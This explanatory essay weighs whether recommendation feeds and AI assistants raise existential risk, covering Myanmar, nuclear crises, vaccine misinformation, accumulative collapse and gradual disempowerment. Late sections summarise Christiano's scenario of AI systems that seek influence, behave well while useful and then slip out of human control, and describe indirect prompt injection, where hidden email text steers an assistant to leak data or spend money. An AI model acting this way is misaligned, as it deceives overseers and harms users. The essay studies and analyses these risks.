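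**How much did Facebook matter?** Samet and colleagues surveyed 4,280 people across Myanmar in 2018, asking whether they would accept someone of another religion or ethnicity as a neighbour, colleague or relative by marriage. Intolerance was common, but Facebook users were less intolerant than non-users, and frequent users were no more intolerant than occasional ones. They also point out that the army had carried out similar campaigns against the Rohingya in 1978 and 1991–92, long before social media.

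Their survey can't show how Facebook affected its users' tolerance. Users were younger, more urban and better educated than non-users, and might have been even more tolerant without Facebook. In *When Facebook Is the Internet*, Tähtinen (2024) compared areas with and without access to Facebook, using mobile phone coverage as a stand-in for access. Across the country, areas with access had no more ethnic conflict than areas without. In the region of the Rohingya crisis, however, there was suggestive evidence that access made conflict slightly more likely.

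In *Beyond Hate Speech and Misinformation*, Schissler (2024) argues that a survey of attitudes measures the wrong thing. Schissler, who worked with local organisations in Myanmar, argues that organisers of a genocide have to make people hate the victims and also keep their own side in line, which scholars call in-group policing. Facebook made this easier because a threat against a Buddhist who defended Muslims was public, so everyone else could learn from it. BSR's interviews offer some support, since activists described censoring themselves after harassment on the site.

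If Schissler is right, Facebook could have helped the army without making anyone more intolerant. Someone willing to live next to a Rohingya family would give a tolerant answer in the survey and still say nothing when the killing started. Experiments that measure users' opinions would not detect this effect either.

Facebook therefore probably made the persecution of the Rohingya worse, but nobody has established by how much. It is even harder to separate the effect of its ranking system from the effects of the army's pages, private messages and weak moderation. In mid-2014 the company had one Burmese-speaking moderator for all of Myanmar. It later hired about a hundred, but moderation is still a problem. Human Rights Myanmar recently monitored more than 600 hateful posts on three platforms. Facebook deleted half of those on its site during the monitoring, and left most of the rest up even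 after the group reported them.

### In a nuclear crisis

Myanmar's army had no nuclear weapons, so its example doesn't show that recommenders can lead to nuclear war. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram has no arrow from social media to nuclear war. It links nuclear war to tension between states, which the paper attributes mainly to an AI arms race and cyberattacks. To argue that a recommender makes nuclear war more likely, we also have to argue that what people see in their feeds affects how their governments treat one another.

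Recommendation engines are more likely to affect the risk of nuclear war through leaders' decisions than through the launch systems themselves. Nuclear-armed states watch for missiles with satellites and radar, which would not pick up a viral post about an attack. But the post could affect what a leader believes about an enemy's intentions, or how much public pressure the leader faces.

False news online has raised nuclear tensions at least once, on a small scale. In December 2016 a website published an invented story in which an Israeli minister threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, believed it and tweeted a reminder that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry replied on Twitter that the story was false, and the dispute went no further.

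Faster news could also give leaders less time to decide. In October 1962, President Kennedy and his advisers spent almost a week discussing the Soviet missiles in Cuba before they told the public. Several of them wanted to bomb the sites at first, but Kennedy settled on a naval blockade. Today, satellite photographs of the missiles might reach millions of people on the first afternoon, along with demands for an immediate response. *Three Tweets to Midnight* (2020), a collection of essays edited by Trinkunas, Lin and Loehrke, considers such dangers. It relies mostly on psychology and earlier crises, because there has never been a nuclear war in the age of social media.

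The closest recent test came in May 2025, when India and Pakistan fought for four days. Social media users and Indian television channels spread false reports of major victories, including an attack on the port of Karachi that never took place. The two governments agreed to a ceasefire anyway. We can't tell from one crisis that ended well whether the false reports had made it more dangerous, and because television also spread them, it is hard to blame recommendation feeds in particular.

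Online attention can also restrain governments. Zeitzoff (2018), in *Does Social Media Influence Conflict?*, compared hourly records of the 179-hour war between Israel and Hamas in 2012 with each side's support on social media. Shifts in international support were followed by less intense fighting, especially from Israel, and had more effect than the actions of the United States, Egypt or the UN. That was a conventional war in which outsiders could see the victims. In a nuclear crisis, most of the pressure might come from a frightened public at home and could push leaders to escalate.

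### In a pandemic

Researchers know more about vaccination, because they could run experiments during the COVID-19 pandemic. For *Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation* (2021), Loomba and colleagues showed people in Britain and the United States several false or misleading posts about vaccines. The share who said they would definitely get vaccinated fell by 6.2 percentage points in Britain and 6.4 in the United States, relative to people who saw accurate information.

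This shows what misinformation can do to people who see it, but many people saw very little. *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (Allen, Watts and Rand, 2024) combined experiments on how persuasive different stories were with data on how often American users saw them in early 2021. It estimated that stories fact-checkers had flagged as false reduced the average user's intention to get vaccinated by only 0.05 percentage points, while unflagged stories that encouraged doubts about vaccines reduced it by about 2.3 points.

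Many of these unflagged stories were accurate. One of the most widely seen was a newspaper report about a healthy doctor who had died two weeks after a vaccination. Some falsehoods were more persuasive, but far fewer people saw them. So a platform could remove every false post and most of the damage would remain. A ranking system that promotes whatever gets a reaction will also tend to promote stories like the one about the doctor.

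Across about 233 million American Facebook users, 2.3 points is a change in roughly 5 million people's vaccination intentions. That could lead to a considerable number of deaths in a pandemic, though not everyone who intends to get vaccinated does so. The estimate also covers everything people saw on Facebook, so we can't tell from it how many would have seen the same stories in a chronological feed or a newspaper.

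The advert system can also help to fight a disease. For *Effects of a large-scale social media advertising campaign on holiday travel and COVID-19 infections*, Breza and colleagues (2021) ran Facebook adverts in randomly chosen areas, with doctors and nurses asking people to stay at home for Thanksgiving and Christmas. In the two weeks or so after each holiday, these areas had 3.5% fewer recorded infections than areas without the adverts. The study suggests that feeds and adverts can protect people, and its evidence is unusually good because it measures illness and not just what people say they will do.

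It is unclear how far this applies to a disease that could threaten the human species. COVID-19 killed well under 1% of the people it infected in most countries, so a young person who doubted the vaccine would probably come to no harm. If a disease killed half the people who caught it, the danger would be obvious and people might be much less swayed by rumours. But a government might have only a week or two to persuade people to isolate, and a rumour could do great damage in that time. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also worry that rivalry between states could encourage the development of biological weapons. They cite Ord's observation that the international treaty banning such weapons has an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

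### From mass death to extinction

Even a full nuclear war would probably leave survivors. The explosions and radiation would kill an enormous number of people, but most of the deaths would come later, from hunger. Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where rain can't wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years, causing a nuclear winter in which temperatures would drop and harvests would fail.

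In *Global food insecurity and famine*, Xia and colleagues (2022) combined models of the climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would starve after a nuclear war. They found that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. The larger war would still leave over a billion people alive two years later. Food supplies would hold up best in Australia and New Zealand, which are far from the likely targets and grow a lot of wheat relative to their populations.

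Scientists disagree about whether the winter would be so severe. Its severity depends largely on how much soot the fires produce and how high it rises. In *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues simulated a burning city and found that most of the soot from an India–Pakistan war would stay too low to cool the planet for long. Critics replied that the team had modelled a suburb with too little to burn. If Reisner's team is right, the famine would be much smaller and extinction even less likely.

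After 5 billion deaths, humanity would go extinct only if something also killed the people in places with food. Disease, further wars or the collapse of trade and medicine might kill many of them, and these causes would be more dangerous together than alone. But a chain of events becomes less likely with each step it requires. Survivors in New Zealand could have children even if the world economy never recovered, though whether they could rebuild a civilisation is a separate question.

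### Multiplying the chain

Suppose that the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year, that feeds raise it by a twentieth, and that 1% of nuclear wars would end in extinction. All three numbers are invented. Feeds then add 0.05 percentage points to the yearly chance of war, or 1 in 2,000. Multiplying by the 1% chance of extinction gives:

1% × 1/20 × 1% = 1 in 200,000 a year.

Because the numbers are multiplied together, doubling any one of them doubles the answer. The important difference between them is how wrong each could be. The table shows how the answer changes when one number is varied at a time, again using invented ranges.

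| What changes | Range | Effect of feeds on the yearly chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | Adds 1 in 200,000 |
| Yearly chance of nuclear war | 0.3% to 3% | Adds between 1 in 670,000 and 1 in 67,000 |
| What feeds do to that chance | Cut it by 5% to raise it by 20% | Anything from removing 1 in 200,000 to adding 1 in 50,000 |
| Chance that the war ends in extinction | 0.01% to 10% | Adds between 1 in 20 million and 1 in 20,000 |

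The size of the estimated risk depends most on the chance that a nuclear war would end in extinction. We know so little about this chance that the table varies it from a hundredth of the starting figure to ten times that figure. It depends on soot, crops and how survivors behave, not on recommenders. Whether feeds raise or lower the risk of extinction depends on whether they make war more or less likely.

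History offers limited guidance on the chance of nuclear war. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since August 1945. If the risk of nuclear use had been a constant 3.7% a year, there would still have been about a 5% chance of getting through that period safely. A much lower yearly risk fits the record just as well.

The starting figures may also be too high. Together they imply that nuclear war has about a 1 in 100 chance of causing extinction over a century. In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance at about 1 in 1,000, including collapses from which humanity never recovers. If feeds raised his figure by a twentieth, they would add 1 in 20,000 over the century, or about 1 in 2 million a year.

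### Is everything a risk factor?

If a recommender counts as an existential risk factor because it affects politics, so does almost everything else. Television, school textbooks, the price of bread and a president's health can all affect whether a country goes to war, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's method could produce a diagram for any of them. The label is therefore uninformative until somebody estimates the size of the effect, or at least shows that it is larger than the effect of other things we might worry about, though this doesn't make their argument wrong.

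Feeds can also do good. BSR's interviewees credited Facebook with a large increase in free expression in Myanmar, and activists there used it to organise peaceful protests. Feeds can spread warnings about outbreaks as well as rumours about vaccines. The paper mostly leaves out these benefits, so it can't show that the world would be safer without recommenders.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen answer the objection that the probabilities are tiny with an argument Bostrom made in 2002. They argue that extinction would be so bad that even a very small reduction in its probability is worth a lot. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1 in 200,000 chance of extinction each year is equivalent to an average of 40,000 deaths a year, about as many as die on American roads. The number is far larger if you also count the generations who would never be born.

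That is a good reason not to ignore small probabilities, but it doesn't establish whether a small effect raises or lowers the risk. If feeds slightly reduced the chance of war, the same multiplication would give an equally strong reason to protect them. The argument also applies to television and textbooks, so it doesn't show that recommenders deserve attention first.

The case for caution is stronger if we also count nuclear wars that wouldn't cause extinction. In the worked example, feeds add a 1 in 2,000 chance of nuclear war each year. If an average nuclear war killed 500 million people, that would average 250,000 deaths a year, about six times the figure for extinction. Slowing the spread of unverified reports on a platform during a military crisis could therefore be worthwhile even if no nuclear war could kill everyone. Companies already have ways to do this. In 2018, Warofka wrote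 that Facebook had begun using AI to find violent and dehumanising comments in Myanmar and show them to fewer people until a reviewer had checked them.

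## Could many smaller harms add up to a collapse that cannot be reversed?

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a single chain, from a feed to a war to extinction, leaves out how different harms can make each other worse. A country copes less well with a long power cut if people distrust the government, and a false rumour does more damage if many people are out of work. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) that many AI harms, none of them a threat to humanity alone, could combine until civilisation collapses permanently. She also co-wrote the study of a simulated recommender that learned to polarise its users.

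### Decisive and accumulative risk

In the usual picture, which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, an existential catastrophe from AI would be an abrupt, enormous event, such as a superintelligence turning the planet into paperclip factories. Her alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where individually negligible emissions add up to a significant effect.

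Kasirzadeh contrasts her view with Ord's. In a passage she quotes, Ord uses "catastrophe" to mean "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events", and says a true existential catastrophe must be the moment at which humanity failed. The disagreement is partly about words, because Kasirzadeh's slow build-up also ends in a trigger. Ord could call that trigger the decisive event and everything before it risk factors.

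The difference matters more for what researchers study. Those looking for a decisive event will study machines powerful enough to cause one, and can ignore recommenders. If Kasirzadeh is right, manipulation, surveillance and insecure gadgets belong to the same subject as superintelligence. She thinks it is a mistake to study them separately.

### How small shocks could spread

Kasirzadeh bases her argument on systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. Her analysis follows a disturbance through four stages, which a stock-market crash can illustrate. First, a trading program makes an error. Second, other programs react to it, so the effect spreads. Third, their selling pushes prices down, which sets off more selling. Fourth, past some threshold, banks start to fail and the market can no longer recover by itself.

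She applies this to the economy, politics and the military. Problems in one can spread to the others or reinforce themselves within it. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance, which further weakens democratic institutions. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each damage a few parts of society, whereas a superintelligence would disrupt everything from a single source. As the damage spreads, society gets worse at repairing itself.

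The argument depends on damage building up faster than people repair it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a society's ability to cope starts at 100 points, a severe shock removes 40, and a society below 20 can't rebuild. If the shock comes in the first year, the society is left with about 60 points and recovers. But if AI does 5 points of damage a year and people repair only 2, the society loses 3 points a year. After 14 years it has 58, and the same shock takes it down to 18, which is too low to rebuild.

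If feeds cause one of those 5 points, switching them off would delay the danger from year 14 to year 21 but not remove it. If people instead learned to repair 5 points a year, the society could survive the shock at any time. So a recommender could contribute to a collapse without being its main cause, but only if damage outpaces repair for long enough. Nobody has measured any of these quantities in a real society.

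### Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates how the harms might combine with a scenario set in 2040, called the "perfect storm MISTER" after the harms' initials. By then, AI assistants and internet-connected devices are part of almost everything people do, and five kinds of harm have been building up.

| Harm | The situation by 2040 | Where everyday systems come in |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible | AI assistants built into recommenders keep adapting to how people respond |
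| Insecurity | Criminals steal identities on a large scale, and small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens | Hackers break into smart mirrors and refrigerators and use networks of hijacked devices to attack power grids |
| Surveillance and erosion of trust | Democracies monitor people much as dictatorships do, and people censor themselves | No particular product |
| Economic destabilisation | Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth | No particular product |
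| Rights infringement | AI profiles people unfairly, and breaches of privacy are routine | Constant collection of personal data |

Targeted adverts enter a step earlier, in her account of politics, as one of the ways in which AI could gradually manipulate public opinion.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose electricity, already unstable financial markets crash, and riots follow. After years of fakes and propaganda, people don't trust one another or the authorities, which slows every attempt to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail too. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and an irreversible collapse becomes a real possibility.

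In this scenario, the recommender makes the blackout harder to recover from. This is more plausible than the recommender causing the blackout, but it requires feeds to have damaged public trust far more than the experiments of the 2020s have detected. Kasirzadeh's manipulators are also much more capable than a click predictor, because they keep up a consistent line of persuasion and adjust it to each person.

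Attackers can use home devices against the power grid. Engineers could repair the damage in normal times, but in the 2040 scenario they have to do so during a financial crash and a wave of riots.

Kasirzadeh writes that no single AI application in her scenario poses an immediate existential threat, but some of them are very powerful. In 2040, the scenario's AI has replaced a large part of the workforce, maintains and improves itself, and helps people with little expertise make pathogens. Without those systems, the scenario would include only polluted feeds, surveillance, unstable markets and hacked refrigerators, and would make a much weaker case for permanent collapse.

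Kasirzadeh's scenario also stops before extinction. It ends with wars and a breakdown that might be irreversible, which would count as an existential catastrophe under the definition she uses. She does not describe how the last survivors would die. Extinction would take the same further steps as after a nuclear war.

### Would societies let it happen?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilisations have collapsed without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, so a failure can spread everywhere. Her example is COVID-19, a local crisis that quickly disrupted economies around the world. These connections do make a global crisis more likely, but the example doesn't show that such a crisis would be permanent. The world economy recovered from the pandemic, and the same connections carried vaccines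 and medical research across borders.

She also considers the objection that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. She answers that the complexity is realistic and that regulators should monitor it, much as financial regulators watch for risks that build up across many banks. To do this, they would need to know how much damage is dangerous. Kasirzadeh leaves those thresholds, and the method for calculating the combined risk, to later research, and suggests computer simulations as a next step. She sees "no inherent reason" to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. That may be true, but it doesn't establish how likely either one is. Until somebody specifies a threshold, people could count almost any bad decade as evidence for the hypothesis but couldn't refute it by pointing to a good one.

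In a more recent critique, *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the people in Kasirzadeh's scenario do very little to stop what is happening to them, and that every feedback loop makes the danger worse. New technology has historically provoked resistance too. English textile workers known as the Luddites smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters drew attention to the same cause in 2023, when their union demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička also thinks a uniform worldwide decline is unlikely, because the European Union's labour protections might soften job losses and China's government can restrict what companies release.

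Jedlička slightly overstates the case. Kasirzadeh's graph of accumulating risk zigzags to allow for local recoveries, and she expects collapse only once society's ability to correct itself has worn down. But she doesn't explain why people would stop making corrections. They are still correcting recommenders. YouTube stopped ranking by clicks, and X changed how it weighs replies. Neither company fixed everything, but in the invented example's terms, repairs are above zero.

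Resistance might also fail. The Luddites had little lasting effect, and Jedlička warns against assuming that our society will escape this trap because societies have usually escaped such traps before. Conflict between AI's supporters and opponents could also turn violent, which would be another shock to a weakened society.

### Optimising what is easy to measure

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had already described a slow catastrophe in the March 2019 post *What failure looks like*. His scenario is closer than Kasirzadeh's to what recommenders do today, because it begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not.

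A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and use more of the ones that work. Trial and error is little help in getting Bob to work out whether he *should* vote for her, because no quick measurement shows whether he reached a good answer. Christiano gives other pairs of goals like these, such as reducing reported crimes and actually preventing crime. Machine learning can test an enormous number of strategies, so it will help much more with the measurable goal in each pair.

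In Christiano's story, this gradually distorts every large institution. Companies increase their profits by manipulating customers. The police reduce complaints by suppressing them, and lawmakers get better at seeming to solve problems. For a time, people notice when a measure has gone wrong and replace it. Eventually society becomes too complicated for people to do this unaided, so they give that job to AI as well, and judge its work by another imperfect measure. Countries that slow down fall behind. People may get richer throughout, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

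A feed that ranks posts by engagement is a good example of the first stage, since engagement is easy to count. But people can still notice the problem with feeds and change the measure, as YouTube did. Christiano's catastrophe requires AI that outperforms human reasoning across business, policing and government, including at correcting other AI.

The second half of the post requires even more, because it concerns systems that understand the world in detail and have learned to seek influence, which helps with almost any goal. They behave well while that is useful to them. Then a war, natural disaster or cyberattack causes several automated systems to fail together, and people can't get control back. As in Kasirzadeh's ending, a shock hits a world that has become fragile. The important difference is that powerful AI systems with goals of their own remain afterwards.

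In the comments, Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, objected that the post's gentle wording hid its implications. He argued that if AI systems with bad goals ended up in charge, they would also control the armies and could kill people or take everything they had. Christiano agreed that there had been a miscommunication and called the first half of the post "misleading" in one respect. He expected AI that could cause a catastrophe to arrive only shortly before an explosive acceleration in technology, so the period in which people slowly lose control might last only a year or so.

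Shulman also doubted that the slow stage could last. If people had AI that mostly did what they wanted, they would use it to make better AI and to reverse problems such as Facebook's pursuit of clicks. If they had already lost the power to do that, they would soon lose almost everything else. On this view, manipulative feeds are either a problem that better AI helps to fix or a small part of a much larger disaster. Christiano thought people would most likely solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

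### When institutions stop needing people

People could also lose control if the institutions that serve them no longer had a reason to. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this "gradual disempowerment" in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper for a leading machine-learning conference. People influence economies and governments partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly by being necessary. Kulveit summarises the argument in a February 2025 post, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*. He writes that societies serve human interests mostly because humans are so useful to them, and that we should expect this to weaken when human thinking stops being useful.

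A government that relies on its citizens to pay taxes, run its offices and fight in its army has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. If machines did all the work, the government could get its revenue from the machines and its security from automated weapons. Elections might continue, but the government would lose much less by ignoring the results. These changes would reinforce each other, because whoever controlled the wealth could also shape culture and politics.

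David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, defended its argument in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. Wiblin asked why people couldn't simply own the AI and live on the profits. Duvenaud compared such owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land and had the political connections but still missed out on most of the new wealth. Owners who contribute nothing to an economy and don't understand it may find that nobody respects their property rights. Duvenaud admitted he had no "slam-dunk story" for why humans couldn't go on collecting a small share forever.

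Duvenaud also expects the resistance that Jedlička finds missing. If 30% or 40% of people had no job, they would have plenty of time to protest, and AI to help them organise. But Duvenaud thinks a government facing that much disruption would restrict protests, and would no longer need to let people move freely to get to work. Jedlička is less convinced that an automated security force would control a revolution, and neither can point to a precedent for a state that needs none of its citizens.

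**How the AI would have to differ from a feed.** The argument works only if machines can replace human workers, and in its full form they must do everything people can do, more cheaply. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws the route as a flowchart in which capable AI spreads, takes people's jobs and leaves them unable to pay for basic needs. A recommender takes over one small job, choosing what to show, and its owners still depend heavily on people. Human users write most of the posts, and advertisers pay for clicks because a person might buy something. This dependence gives the company a reason to keep its users as customers, though it doesn't make the feed good for them.

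Recommenders have a clearer role in one extension of the argument. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a sequence in which selectively amplified outrage makes public debate look like an inefficient way to reach decisions, so governments hand more decisions to AI. People then lose the skill to make those decisions themselves, and later the ability to challenge them. A recommendation feed could amplify the outrage, but every later step depends on an AI good enough to govern, and Sahoo sets the scenario around 2049.

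*Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Kulveit and colleagues' theory assumes today's institutions serve people well enough to notice and correct their own mistakes. If they don't, people have less influence to lose than the theory implies, but they are also less able to keep what they have.

**Losing control and dying out.** A commenter on the LessWrong post *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* called disempowerment a real problem but "not really an existential threat by itself". Under Ord's definition, it could be an existential threat if humans permanently lost the power to shape their future, but it would not be extinction. Duvenaud describes how scarcity could lead from disempowerment to extinction. People might live in luxury for a long time while the machine economy kept doubling, but eventually some basic resource,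 such as land or energy, would run short. Whoever ran the economy might then ask why one family should have an acre of land that could support millions of digital minds.

Duvenaud put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%, but defined it as the destruction of almost everything Duvenaud values, after which people might still be alive. Duvenaud lowered the estimate to 5% or 10% when asked to count a future full of thriving non-human beings as good. Most of the higher estimate therefore depends on a judgement about which futures are worth having. Duvenaud also thought gradual disempowerment would most likely be only partly complete when people failed to align an AI or an AI took over much faster.

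### A loss that kills nobody

Recommendation feeds fit best into the argument that AI threatens abilities and experiences people think of as part of being human, though the species will survive their loss. Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, makes this argument in Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat*, where he writes that AI is existential "in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense".

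People's judgement gets worse if they rarely make decisions, and algorithms now help decide whom to hire, who gets a loan and what to watch. Eisikovits argues that recommendation engines exist to replace happy accidents with prediction. An example of such an accident is finding a favourite band because a friend was late and the bar had live music.

The 2023 essay's claim that AI can't make and carry out complicated plans is out of date. Its argument about recommenders doesn't depend on that claim, but the essay lacks the evidence the argument needs. Half the purpose of X's feed is to find posts from strangers, and a user may come across more unfamiliar things there than in a local newspaper. Researchers could measure whether feeds reduce chance encounters overall, and the answer may differ between a music app and a political feed.

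Weaker judgement could still matter to survival if people gave up much larger decisions. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) argues that people will hand more choices to AI as it gets smarter, until deciding for themselves only gets them worse results. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same process in institutions, where each decision to delegate may be reasonable but together they leave people unable to challenge the outcome. It distinguishes how much influence people have at a given time from the chance that they lose it permanently. Someone who lets Netflix pick every film has little influence over what they watch, but can take it back by searching for a title. A country that had handed its courts, army and power stations to machines might be unable to take back control.

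## What changes when assistants and feeds run on general-purpose models?

Command-style assistants seemed harmless partly because they model so little of the world. The general-purpose models now replacing them learned from text about armies, power stations and off switches, so this reason for thinking assistants are harmless needs to be checked again.

### What runs Siri, Alexa and Google's assistant

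In January 2026, Google and Apple announced in a joint statement that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini models (Google, 2026). Siri AI reached the public that September with iOS 27 (Christoffel, 2026, *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*). Apple describes the models behind it as a family of five, "custom-built in collaboration with Google". The smallest runs on the phone and has 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. The most capable runs in Google's data centres and handles complex reasoning and "agentic tool use". Siri AI is related to Gemini but is a separate product. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, told reporters that Apple uses none of the models Google deploys to its own customers (Miller, 2026, *Craig Federighi details Apple's collaboration with Google for Siri AI*).

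Alexa+ runs on Amazon's Nova models and Anthropic's Claude, and has been free for American Prime members since February 2026. Google is retiring its old Assistant. Gemini was replacing it on Android phones by late September 2026, as Li (2026) reported in *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android*. Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays on 2 August 2027, according to Schenck (2026) in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*.

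The companies' own documents describe what each assistant may do and when it should ask first.

| Assistant | Examples of what it can do | What needs the user's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Siri AI | Search messages, emails and photos; draft an email; edit and share pictures | Actions that Apple's software rates as high-risk, such as deleting photos |
| Alexa+ | Order takeaways, reserve tables, book rides and home repairs, buy from Amazon | The details of a booking, and any cancellation that carries a fee |
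| Gemini on Android | Operate other apps to book a ride or order groceries | Starting the task, the final purchase, and some steps such as messaging a driver |

Siri's check is the best documented. Apple's developer talk *Secure your app* explains that each action carries a label describing its side effects, such as destroying data or sending it elsewhere. Before Siri AI carries out an action, a separate program assesses the risk from that label and the current state of the device. If the risk is high, the phone asks the user, and a refusal blocks the action. Because this program sits outside the language model, a model that errs or is manipulated can't simply skip it. Apple's *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents* notes that developers can also require the owner to unlock the phone first.

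Alexa+ can make some purchases under a rule the user set earlier, without asking them to approve each one. A shopper who has set up automatic buying can name a target price for a shirt, and Alexa+ will order it when the price drops to that level, according to Amazon's guide to shopping on the Echo Show. For haircut and massage bookings, Alexa+ waits until the user has confirmed the details, Amazon says in *How to Book Local Services with Alexa+*.

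Google's *Android's Agentic Future* says Gemini "is designed to require user confirmation before making purchases", but Google's help page *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* warns that it may complete a purchase without permission and tells users that they are responsible for what it does. For these tasks, Gemini works in a virtual phone in the background, where the user can watch, take over or stop it. A separate feature, Gemini Agent, works in a live web browser and can run tasks on a schedule. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* says that if a scheduled task runs while the user is offline, the user may be unable to stop it.

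All of these assistants are also open to an attack that the old ones were not, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. A language model receives the user's request and any emails or web pages it needs as one stream of text, so an instruction hidden in an email can work as a command. Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* explains why this is dangerous in an assistant that can read private data, take in text from strangers and send information out. Apple's engineers call a solution "an active research area". An attacker who found a reliable way to do this could make many phones leak data or spend money before the company fixed the problem. That would be far worse than someone switching on the world's heaters by remote control, but it would still be far from a way to kill everyone.

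### What runs the feeds and adverts

Feeds have adopted the architecture of language models and, more recently, the models themselves. X's ranking model, for example, borrows its design from the language model Grok-1. In October 2025 X's owner, Elon Musk, announced a plan to have Grok itself process every post and video on the site, more than 100 million a day, and match them to users.

Zhai and colleagues at Meta helped start the trend with *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024), which described a "generative recommender" with 1.5 trillion parameters that improved the main measure in a live test by 12.4%. They also found that its quality kept rising predictably as they used more computing power for training. AI companies built ever larger language models because they had seen the same pattern. Meta has since built a similar model for adverts, called GEM, and reported in November 2025 that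 it had raised the number of people who bought something or signed up after seeing an advert by about 5% on Instagram and 3% in the Facebook feed. Kuaishou's OneRec replaces the usual sequence of rough search and careful ranking with a single model. Kuaishou wrote in its 2025 technical report that OneRec handled about a quarter of requests on its two main apps, and that time spent on them had risen by 0.54% and 1.24%.

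A language model estimates the probability of each possible next word from the words so far. A generative recommender applies the same method to a person's history, estimating the probability of each possible next video or action from the videos they have watched and how they responded to each one.

A language model chooses from perhaps 100,000 words and word fragments, but a large platform has billions of videos and gains more every minute. Many generative recommenders therefore represent each video as a short series of codes. One program turns the video into a list of numbers describing its content. A second program finds the closest match in a table of, say, 256 typical lists and records that entry's number as the first code. It then subtracts the match, finds the closest entry to the remainder in a second table, and repeats this with a third. Three tables give 256 × 256 × 256 combinations,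 or nearly 17 million. Similar videos tend to share their first codes, so the model can make a sensible guess about a video that nobody has watched yet.

The recommender then predicts the codes one at a time, just as a language model predicts a word in pieces:

The probability of a video is the chance of its first code, multiplied by the chance of its second code given the first, multiplied by the chance of its third code given the first two.

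If the chances of a video's three codes are 20%, 30% and 10%, the video's probability is their product, 0.6%. The system generates the most probable series of codes and shows the videos those codes stand for.

A model that predicts the next video is trained by the same method as a language model, but each learns only what helps it predict its own data. Learning some chemistry, law or reasoning helps a language model predict the next word in a chemistry textbook, a court judgment or an argument about a robot's off switch. A video recommender benefits instead from learning that people who watch one sourdough tutorial usually watch another. A trillion-parameter model trained on viewing histories would predict them very well, but it could not translate a sentence and could still only choose videos.

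The distinction is less clear when engineers start with a general-purpose model. In *PLUM* (2025), He and colleagues at Google and YouTube took a Gemini model already trained on ordinary text, taught it the codes for YouTube videos, and then trained it to recommend videos. The resulting model was better at finding suitable videos than the heavily tuned system YouTube was using. Some of what Gemini had learned about the world presumably remains in such a model, so we can no longer say that it represents only users, videos and clicks. But it still outputs only videos, and its training rewards it only for choosing ones people will watch.

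General-purpose models also mean that a feed is no longer limited to what people have made. Meta launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos, in September 2025, and both Meta and Google offer advertisers tools that write text and create pictures. An advertiser can connect such a tool to the click predictor, produce a thousand versions of an advert and keep the ones that work. The toenail-fungus adverts came from people guessing what would make readers click. An automated system would search for equivalent adverts itself, and could do so separately for each kind of reader.

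The same models could make feeds better, because they can assess qualities that click counts don't measure. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X, a language model identified the hostile posts. A company that wanted to rank posts by how informative they are can now try it cheaply.

### Is the danger in the model or in the product?

When someone asks Alexa+ for a ten-minute timer, a routing program picks the best model for the task, according to Amazon. The model identifies the request and returns a short instruction that includes the timer's length. Another program then starts the timer. The 2017 Alexa would have produced the same result, and the model's other abilities, such as writing software, don't make the timer more dangerous.

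The same kind of model that powers a voice assistant becomes a very different product when it can browse the web and work for hours unsupervised. Anthropic supplies Claude for Alexa+, but its customers also use Claude as an agent that writes and runs code. What such a system could do depends on the model's abilities, its tools, the checks around it and how long it runs. A safety test of the model alone would miss a flaw in the product, such as a badly designed purchase button, and testing that button wouldn't show what the model might do with a different tool.

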